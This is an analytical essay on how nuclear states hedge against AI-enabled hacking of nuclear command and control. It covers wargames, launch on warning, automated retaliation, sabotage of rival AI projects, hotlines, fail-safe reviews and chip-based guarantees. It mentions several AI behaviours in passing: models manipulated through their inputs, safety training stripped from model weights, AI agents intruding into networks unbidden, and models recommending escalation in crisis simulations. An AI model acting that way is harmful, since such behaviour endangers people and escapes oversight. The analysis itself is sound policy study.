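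Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, makes a broader criticism in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He thinks no government will let a model decide on nuclear war, because leaders trust their own judgement and will not give up the most important decision of their lives. American law calls for a person in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. In his view, studies that put a model in the leader's role therefore focus on an unlikely danger. Like Rendall and colleagues, Singer considers a rival's AI harder to assess than ships or missiles, and he worries more about people misjudging it than about a model deciding on nuclear war. He also thinks nobody will know how opposing military AI systems interact until they meet in a real crisis.

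His argument is persuasive about models that choose to start a war, and Keating's game supports it. It is less reassuring about automatic retaliation, where a leader decides beforehand what a machine or junior officer should do if contact with the capital is lost. Some human teams in the International Crisis Wargame chose automatic retaliation. A model might also advise leaders in a crisis, and its tendency to recommend escalation would then matter even though a person made the final choice. Payne's results are a useful warning about such advice, but they don't show how a human government would respond to a rival whose abilities it can't measure.

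### A game that varied ignorance

Researchers could test the effect of ignorance by keeping the two scenarios of the International Crisis Wargame and changing only the intelligence report about the rival. One group of teams would learn that Other State had an exploit against their NC3, another that it had none, and a third that the intelligence services could not tell. Researchers would also have to ask each team how likely it thought the exploit was. If ignorance is a danger in its own right, the third group should behave worse than an average of the other two, weighted by the third group's estimates. Otherwise its behaviour would reflect only the ordinary risk that the exploit existed.

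The main obstacle is the number of players needed. If ignorance raised the share of teams using nuclear weapons from 10 to 25 per cent, researchers would need nearly 100 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Three groups with five players to a team would require about 1,450 people, two and a half times as many as took part in the original. Measuring nuclear alerts or predelegation would require fewer players because teams choose them more often. Both can lead to nuclear use by accident.

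A survey would cost less, but respondents may not understand the scenario as well as players do. Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players in an online version of their game and to people answering a survey. Of the players, 97.5 per cent correctly answered questions about its details, against 73 per cent of the survey respondents. Misunderstanding would be especially harmful in a study of uncertainty, because one group must understand that nobody knows whether the threat is real.

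Language models could play hundreds of such games in a few hours. League and Dawson see this as the models' great advantage, but compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. Models might help designers find confusing instructions before people play. Schneider's experience offers some encouragement about recruiting the people needed for the results themselves. She told The Record that cyber experts and nuclear experts handle the crises very similarly and differ mainly in the details of what they order. If that also holds for people without expertise, many of the players could be students, although no game can show whether presidents would play the same way.

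## How do states protect themselves in peacetime when they doubt their deterrent?

A real government that doubts its second strike can spend years preparing, whereas teams in the International Crisis Wargame had about three hours to respond to a weakness in their command system. The government can build more weapons, keep them readier to launch, arrange for others to retaliate if its leaders cannot, change its equipment, or try to hold back its rival's technology. Most of these measures are older than AI hacking, and several protect a nuclear force much better against missiles than against hackers.

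### More weapons, and more kinds of weapon

A state can make a disarming strike harder by having more weapons than its rival could destroy. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents.

China's arsenal is probably growing fastest. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s, and it expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China is also developing three new fields of missile silos, fitting its submarines with a longer-range missile and giving some of its bombers a nuclear mission again.

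A state can protect its deterrent from cyberattack better by diversifying its weapons than by building more of the same type. Suppose a state has 300 identical missiles, and its rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding an exploit that disables that type. If the state builds 300 more of the same missile, it still has a 20 per cent chance of losing the whole force. If it divides its weapons among three types that each require a separate exploit, and the chances are independent, the risk of losing all of them falls to 0.8 per cent. However, all three types may still receive their orders through the same command network, which extra missiles do not protect.

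A larger arsenal can also frighten the rival, which may overestimate its size. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon eventually reported. China does little to correct such errors. Its officials call the Pentagon's claims exaggerated, but they have barely acknowledged the silo fields.

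### Higher alert and launch on warning

Kristensen and colleagues believe that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. That makes an accidental launch very unlikely, but in a crisis crews would have to fetch and fit the warheads, and a rival might bomb the stores or block the orders first. Keeping warheads on the missiles removes those steps but makes theft, accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. A rival's satellites may also show the change without showing the reason for it.

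The Pentagon expects China to keep many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030, but Kristensen and colleagues think President Xi is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times, given his purges of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. A leader can thus have good reasons to want his weapons ready but also to keep them away from the people who would fire them.

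A state whose missiles are on alert can also plan to launch on warning. Russia's published policy permits nuclear use once the government has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, and the United States keeps the same option.

China appears to be moving toward retaliating on warning of an attack, before incoming missiles explode. According to the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026), Putin named China's early-warning system in 2019 as an area for Russian help. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China could detect incoming missiles with large radars and infrared satellites early enough to retaliate in this way. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China has kept its promise never to use nuclear weapons first but is more interested than before in this "early warning counterstrike".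 If the warning were false, such a counterstrike would break that promise.

American forces guard against false warnings with a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that China probably has no such rule, although it has both kinds of sensor. Chinese researchers concentrate on speed and on programs that combine data from many sensors into one assessment. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. More recently, an official at a Chinese missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

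Fusing data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails, but it can also hide which sensor detected what. Suppose that satellites and radars each give one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong at the same moment about once in 26,000 years. If a single program combines their data and falsely confirms an attack once a century, false confirmations become about 260 times as frequent. An intruder would also need to corrupt only one program.

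Richter and Tom admit they cannot be very confident, because they infer that the rule is missing largely from what Chinese journals do not discuss. A government would have good reason to keep its launch procedures out of journals. Chinese writers have also warned about false alarms. One wrote in the army's newspaper in 2021 that the incidents of 1980 and 1983 were reasons not to automate retaliation.

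Launch on warning is a weak protection against hackers. A state that adopts it depends less on its missiles surviving an attack, but more on sensors, fast communication links and the processing centres where Schneider most fears corrupted data.

### Predelegation and automatic retaliation

If a government fears that an attack will kill its leaders or cut them off, it can authorise others in advance to launch. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. A British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The commander keeps it in a safe and opens it only if a nuclear attack appears to have destroyed the government.

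A hacker can't alter a letter in a safe. But the commander has to judge whether the government still exists, partly from a loss of signals, which can have other causes. Predelegation also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war through error or panic. Several vulnerable teams in the International Crisis Wargame accepted that risk.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, and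 Russia may still keep some form of it.

Perimeter's design gave some protection against hacking. An intruder who cut the link to Moscow would not have triggered it, because the sensors would have detected no explosion. A person also made the final decision to launch, so the system was closer to predelegation than to a machine that fires by itself.

North Korea's law on nuclear forces, which its parliament passed on 8 September 2022, sets a looser condition. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan made beforehand, even if there has been no nuclear explosion. The wording could cover a cyberattack, so an American spy who got into the command network might meet the condition without intending any attack. Outsiders do not know whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with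 standing orders, or whether North Korea has prepared anything at all. This uncertainty helps Kim Jong Un, because an enemy planning to kill him has to consider that the threat may be real.

### Older equipment and new equipment

A state can also protect itself by keeping or restoring equipment that hackers cannot reach. In 2013 the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the agency responsible for guarding Russia's leaders was buying typewriters, after Snowden's leaks had shown how widely American agencies spied on electronic communications. The United States kept old equipment mostly through neglect. One of its systems for coordinating nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

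Old equipment is hard for outsiders to hack, but it breaks down, spare parts run out and the people who understand it retire. The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were also old. Couriers and paper orders are slow, which is a serious problem for missiles in a silo that is minutes from being hit, but much less of one for a submarine that can wait for days. A government that relies on slow methods may therefore need weapons that can survive longer.

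The United States is mostly replacing its old command, communications and early-warning equipment. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this modernisation would cost $79 billion over ten years. The work includes new warning satellites and new aircraft to relay orders to submarines. Modern systems can detect intruders more easily and are easier to repair, but they contain much more software and so probably have more vulnerabilities.

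AI plays only a small part in these protections so far. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence and office work. They name cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one area where work on nuclear uses continues. This is among the safest uses, since a program that searches for flaws doesn't need a role in launch decisions.

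### Which hedges come from fear of hacking?

Governments rarely give a full account of why they change their nuclear forces, but dates and official statements allow some judgements.

| Move | Probable main cause | Part played by fear of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Perimeter system, 1980s | Fear that American missiles would kill Soviet leaders within minutes | None known |
| Russia's nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, announced in 2018 | American missile defence | None known |
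| China's silo fields, visible from 2021 | Probably American missile defence and accurate missiles | Unknown, probably small |
| North Korea's law, 2022 | Fear of a conventional strike on Kim and his command | Possible, after the reported sabotage of missile tests |
| French build-up | Doubts about Europe's security | None known |
| American NC3 modernisation | Ageing equipment, and threats in space and cyberspace | Stated openly |

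The United States is the clearest case because its officials named the threat. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy listed cyberspace among the growing dangers to NC3. The NSA responded even more directly when discoveries by AI companies prompted it to call for a faster change of encryption.

Missile defence explains more of the visible nuclear build-up. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia designed its underwater drones and other new delivery systems to get around missile defences. Putin gave the same reason in 2018, blaming the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences. France has a different reason. The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* reports that President Macron announced a larger arsenal together with an offer to extend its protection over Europe.

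None of the first four moves in the table can be a response to AI hacking as it exists in 2026, because the latest of them, the North Korean law, came nearly three months before the release of ChatGPT. Future hedges may have more to do with AI, though not necessarily with hacking. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects AI to combine data from phones, drones and satellites to track mobile missiles and submarines. Such tracking could make a government lose confidence in its mobile launchers even if its networks were secure.

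### Does doubt lead to riskier uses of AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks the states with the least secure deterrents will be the most tempted to use AI dangerously. In Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he argues that AI offers speed and endurance but is less reliable than older methods. A government that expects to lose its leaders or launchers within minutes gains more from speed and may accept more errors, while one that is sure its submarines could retaliate doesn't need the extra speed and can keep slower, analogue procedures. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more interested in automation than the United States.

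Timing could make this worse. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which people stop checking a machine's output. In one set of experiments, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the computer had not flagged and followed its advice even when their other instruments correctly contradicted it. An insecure state would run the greatest risk if it adopted AI for early warning during the period of excessive trust.

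Horowitz also gives reasons why this may not happen. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and armed forces test their systems because they want them to work. AI could even calm a crisis by recognising a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think. He considers fully automated early warning unlikely, even for states that fear losing their leaders. But he adds that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, so they might prefer machines even if their weapons were secure.

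The evidence for Horowitz's main claim is mixed. He cites Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, and contrasts it with the American general who wanted to keep a crew in the new B-21 bomber. But Russia has one of the two largest arsenals in the world and little reason to doubt that it could retaliate. Horowitz attributes its interest to its weaker conventional forces rather than to such doubt. China fits the claim less well. It spent decades worrying whether its small arsenal would survive an attack, yet in November 2024 it agreed with the United States that people should control nuclear weapons, and Richter and Tom think it unlikely to automate retaliation. The wargame teams that automated retaliation after learning of a vulnerability support his claim. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

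His argument also seems stronger when a government fears missiles than when it fears hackers. Automation can look like a remedy for the first fear, because a machine reacts before the missiles land, but a government that fears hackers has a reason to hesitate, because they might corrupt any program it adds. Singer's essay on AI and nuclear war for AI Frontiers adds that developers have found it very hard to stop opponents from manipulating a model through its inputs, and that there are no data from real nuclear wars with which to train one. Fear of hacking may therefore lead a cautious government to rely on paper and couriers, and a desperate one to automate anyway.

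### Would an automated threat be more credible?

A state might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival as well as to insure itself. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation can make the threat more believable by removing the need for a person to decide to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window so that he can't swerve.

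In two British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia, members of the public found an automated threat more believable than a non-automated one. In the first survey, of 800 people, the share who strongly opposed defying the threat was also higher when it was automated, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. The second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

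The 117 members of parliament were more willing to back down from the automated threat, although they found it no more believable. Chance would produce their nine-point gap only about 2 per cent of the time. Each member read both versions, in random order, which makes the result firmer than it would be with two separate groups of fifty or sixty. But reading both may have encouraged some to give different answers because the researchers seemed to expect it.

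These results give a government some reason to automate, but not a strong one. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first survey still supported defying the threat. Members of the public thought an automated system was over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake, while politicians saw no difference. That is worrying, because politicians would decide whether to build one.

Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose automated nuclear launch systems, but they suggest that automation might make a state's threat to answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons more believable. That would appeal to a government that could not find the flaws in its own command system. It would also be among the most dangerous uses of automation, because a machine would have to distinguish an attack from spying, a technical fault or an AI agent that nobody had sent.

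Others want automation for defence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs an automated retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand, because faster and stealthier weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Their argument is stronger for a surprise missile attack than for hacking. The United States already has submarines at sea that could retaliate after such an attack, so it would gain much less from automation than a state with a few land-based missiles.

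### Sabotaging a rival's AI before it matures

A state could try to stop its rival from building the AI that threatens its nuclear forces, instead of protecting the forces themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to do this. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. A country that had it alone might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Its rivals, they argue, would attack the project rather than wait.

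*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage should deter each state from seeking a monopoly on AI. The threatened actions form a ladder of increasing severity. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then covertly degrade the training of a model, openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre or, in the extreme case, threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the stand-off stable, the paper recommends that states explain the ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services.

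The attacker would have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it could. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Work spread over many laboratories is hard to watch, and a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. A state might attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a real danger. Either side might also attack first because it feared that the other was about to attack on mistaken evidence.

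A state that attacks to stop a rival's breakthrough might often be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that spies would report this 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. After such a report, the chance that the rival is close is only about 19 per cent, so a government that attacked on every report would be wrong about four times in five. Any state looking for a rare event with imperfect spies has this problem.

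Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the final steps to take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice, and argue that inspections and clear warnings would reduce mistakes. Their point about the source of the danger is fair, but it leaves open what a government should do when its intelligence is ambiguous and its rival refuses inspections.

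An essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes instead that faster, more visible progress would be safer than slow progress in secret, because the danger is greatest during the long period when nobody can tell how far others have got. This assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and computing power. They largely cannot do so for hacking, and faster progress would make each published test go out of date sooner.

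Some analysts at RAND want states to make themselves harder to hurt instead of threatening each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) compares this approach with the Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint to this approach.

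Sabotage would do least about the existing danger to nuclear command. The models that took over AISI's hardest network are already built, and an attack on a data centre would not delete copies stored elsewhere or remove malware that a rival had already planted. Most of the sabotage would also require the state to break into its rival's computers. The rival would discover the intrusion during a dispute about AI and could not quickly tell whether the data centres were the only target.

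## What could reduce the danger if verification stays out of reach?

Most of the precautions that states take alone, such as higher alert or a larger arsenal, give their rivals more to fear. Other measures might calm both sides, but traditional arms control is poorly suited to hacking because inspectors cannot count exploits the way they count warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to eighteen inspections a year of the other's bases.

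A substitute for verification will calm a rival only if it changes what the rival believes. A measure that a state could secretly break might also do harm, because the other side could relax when it shouldn't. Measures that a state can take alone, such as backing up its own networks, leave little room for cheating but often give a rival little information. An agreement that a rival could check would be more convincing, but nobody yet knows how to check most of the promises that matter here.

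### Networks that can survive an intrusion

A state can make its nuclear command more resilient without its rival's cooperation. It can add backup channels, keep nuclear links off the networks that serve conventional forces, and use different suppliers so that one exploit does not compromise every system. A government that only pretended to take these steps would mainly endanger itself.

Convincing a rival is harder, because a state that revealed its backup radio would also help the rival work out how to jam it. But a state can show that a system works without revealing how. The US Air Force sometimes launches an unarmed Minuteman III from California on a signal from an aircraft. Foreign governments can see that the missile flew and that the order did not need the underground launch crew, while the signal's encryption stays secret. The test doesn't prove that the link would work under attack,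 but it gives an attacker another system to worry about.

An attacker's uncertainty about its target's backup channels can help the defender. In the earlier worked example, an attacker needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of disabling retaliation before striking. A 99 per cent chance of blocking each of four channels made it 96 per cent sure. If it also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the target has a fifth channel it has never found, its confidence falls to about 86 per cent, and it should hold back. The defender does not have to describe the fifth channel, or even have one. Bluffing about a backup is much safer than bluffing about an exploit, because it makes the rival less keen to attack without making it more afraid. The bluff becomes dangerous if the defender's own leaders come to believe it.

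Separating nuclear from conventional networks helps most if the rival knows which is which. A state could tell its rival which satellites serve only nuclear forces, so that the rival's commanders could avoid them in a conventional war, but this information would also help anyone planning a disarming strike. Resilient communications do little about false data from corrupted sensors. A rival might also suspect that a state with a very robust command system was preparing to fight a nuclear war, especially if the state was building missile defences too.

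### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear state now needs a new kind of review that accounts for AI.

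Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. She also thinks reviewers should ask more than whether a person makes the final decision, because that person may rely on an AI system's assessment of the warning. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models. A good review would therefore need both groups, which means giving some AI researchers access to very secret systems.

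Reviewers could also use the best available AI models to search for flaws, and test how officers respond when their data may be corrupt. Rivals would learn little except that the review had taken place, but even that could reassure them slightly, since an accidental American launch would endanger Russia or China. Governments could compare how they run these reviews, such as who sits on the panel, without exchanging results.

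Fail-safe reviews look for ways a weapon might be used when it should not be. They do not assess whether retaliation would work, and extra safeguards can make that less certain.

### Talking during a crisis

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make a military crisis involving AI less likely from measures that limit the consequences if one happens. Communication links belong mainly to the second group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* lists CATALINK, a project that aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Such a system needs to be resilient because an intruder who disrupted nuclear command might also disrupt ordinary phone lines between governments.

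*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a US-China military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It would be useful if an AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders from anyone in Washington.

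A guilty government could send the same message, but an innocent one could do more to prove itself by telling its rival where the malware was and how it got in. This would be easier to believe because disclosure would end the access, which a state preparing an attack would be very reluctant to give up. However, an attacker might sacrifice one exploit to protect another, and intelligence agencies would resist revealing anything in the few minutes a crisis might allow.

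In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by agreeing to notify each other immediately if they saw signs of interference with their missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A notification gives the other side a chance to explain or stop. But it also alerts a real intruder that the intrusion has been detected, so a frightened government might prefer to keep quiet.

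Chinese officials might not answer a hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University whom Baptista and Chen cite, notes that they refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline would therefore work better if Chinese leaders authorised a few simple messages in advance.

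Regular meetings might build the necessary habits. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the maritime safety talks that the US and Chinese armed forces have held since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, when tension was high after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

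Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests focusing first on misuse by people outside government, including AI-enabled cyber incidents. This is probably the easiest topic to start with because neither government has to discuss its own hackers. It would help reduce the risk that one state blames another for a third party's intrusion, but it would not address what the two governments fear from each other.

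### Promises to leave nuclear command alone

A government could announce that it will not attack a rival's nuclear command, but a government planning an attack could just as easily say the same. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of this "cheap talk", though they think sustained diplomacy still provides some evidence of a state's intentions.

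Even weak evidence might matter to a defender close to its threshold for striking first. In the earlier example, a defender that trusted its own exploit would strike first if it put the chance of attack above 20 per cent. It put the chance at 30 per cent, partly because it saw a 50 per cent chance that its rival's leaders trusted their exploit. If a pledge lowered that 50 per cent to 30, the estimated chance of attack would fall to 18 per cent and the defender would wait. Nobody knows whether a real pledge would have that much effect. A pledge would be more believable from a state whose military plans did not depend on counterforce attacks, but US plans currently do.

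Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes a narrower rule, under which only people could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI attacking nuclear command on its own, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase for different practices. The victim of an attack could not tell from the malware whether a person had approved the attack. But both governments have reason to keep such a rule, because neither wants a program to start a nuclear crisis by mistake. The rule would still allow an attack that a person ordered. Baptista and Chen report that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

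A mutual ban on all cyber operations against NC3 would go further, but the two sides would first have to agree on which systems it covered. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites. Those are mostly reactors and fuel plants, which are hard to hide. A list of the networks that carry launch orders would be far more sensitive, and without such a list, a state could claim it did not know a system was off limits.

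The ban would also have to say whether it covered spying. If spying were allowed, an intruder could claim to be only looking. Banning it would take away a source of reassurance for each side, since an American spy who can see that Russian crews are not preparing to launch gives Washington a reason to stay calm. To check for breaches, inspectors would need access to the networks the ban was meant to protect, and they would still have to work out who had planted anything they found.

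Time is the main obstacle to cheating, because an intruder would have to stay hidden until a crisis came. If, for illustration, defenders had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding an intruder, the chance of discovery over five years would be about 41 per cent. The intruder would still probably escape notice, but a government that feared the consequences of discovery might think the risk too high.

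A ban could also make each discovery more frightening. In the earlier illustration, there were nineteen spying intrusions for each one that prepared an attack, so a discovered intrusion had a 5 per cent chance of being the attacker's. If a ban stopped eighteen of the nineteen spying intrusions but not the attacker, there would be far fewer discoveries, but that chance would rise to 50 per cent. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand how a victim would respond to finding an intruder. A private demand for an explanation would be a better first step than a nuclear alert.

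### Published tests

AISI's published evaluations provide a little transparency without any treaty. Perry World House (2026) points out that because AI has commercial origins, its testing standards are partly public, which makes them easier to refer to in an agreement than secret military programmes. For example, governments could promise to tell each other when one of their companies' models passes a named hacking test.

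Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a state published low scores to reassure its rival, the rival would suspect that it had left out its best model or hadn't tried very hard to get high scores. Published tests can therefore raise a rival's estimate of the danger much more easily than they can lower it.

Perry World House argues that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt AI slowly, and that this matters more than how fast AI improves. The argument is good for weapons and staff work, which depend on training and doctrine. It is less convincing for hacking, because a small team at an intelligence agency can start using a new model without changing how an army works.

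### Guarantees built into AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed way for states to make promises about AI that others can check. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that could verify what the chip had done and limit what it could do. A state might then prove, for instance, that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size, without handing over its models.

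A rival would suspect that whoever designed the second processor had left a back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each make their own version, and the device would lock if their outputs ever differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take a random sample of devices apart. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, but less than a 10 per cent chance if only 100 had been tampered with. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

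A state could also avoid the system by stockpiling ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations, as these agencies already do with nuclear technology. The two accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape, but think this would matter little for governing the most powerful models.

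It would matter more for hacking. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but using one to attack a network takes very little computing, as the Zero Energy runs showed. A state could obey limits on training and still use an existing model on a few unregistered chips to attack nuclear command. The guarantees also could not reveal exploits that the state had already stored. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop. If it worked, it could do more than any other measure to show that a rival was not training a dangerous new model, which would help ease the long-term fear that one country will gain an overwhelming lead.

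### Restraint by the country in the lead

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could respond if rivals feared that American AI would soon make their nuclear forces useless. Those rivals might start a war to prevent it. The United States could try to convince them that it would never use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

It is difficult for a state to convince rivals of its restraint because an aggressive state would also want to seem restrained until it was ready. An aggressive state would willingly spend heavily on making its models follow a code of conduct, for example, because the expense would be the same whatever it did later. A public promise is a little better, since breaking it damages a country's reputation. But a state with an overwhelming lead might not care what others thought, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a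 foreign rival. A later president might also have different aims.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The attacker in the worked example stood to gain 10 and had to be 95 per cent sure of success. If attacking also meant losing a deposit worth 5, it would have to be 97.5 per cent sure. A deposit above 10 would make every attack a loss. But if AI raised the gain from 10 to 50, an attacker with a deposit of 10 would need to be only 80 per cent sure, so the deposit would have to grow with the gain.

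One possible way to reduce the danger is for the United States to house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to retake them, but it would have to do so at the same time as the attack. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

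Other proposals would be easier to carry out. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for their models, so that a model would refuse to help with an attack that threatened a rival's survival. But a government might obtain a version without the rule, and anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply remove the training that enforces it. Congress could also demand earlier and fuller notice of covert action. But since 2018, American law has treated secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which fall outside the rules on covert action. To reassure anyone about hacking, Congress would have to change both the covert action rules and the rules for military cyber operations.

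Patell and Guest are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive AI advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. The United States would only have to convince such a rival that attacking is worse than waiting, without proving its good intentions. This seems right for a government that is only moderately afraid, but one that already expects the worst could treat its uncertainty as a reason not to wait. Restraint by the leading AI power also does not reduce the danger from a smaller nuclear state that overestimates its own hackers.

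### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

New START expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Much of the checking had ended before the treaty expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

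Since then, governments have mostly issued statements about dialogue and human control.

| Date | What governments said or agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States would keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted similar policies. | Russia and China |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. | AI in warning and planning, and any means of checking |
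| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for AI incidents. | Enforcement and verification |
| 19 November 2026 | The United States, China and Russia said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. | A timetable and arms-control talks |

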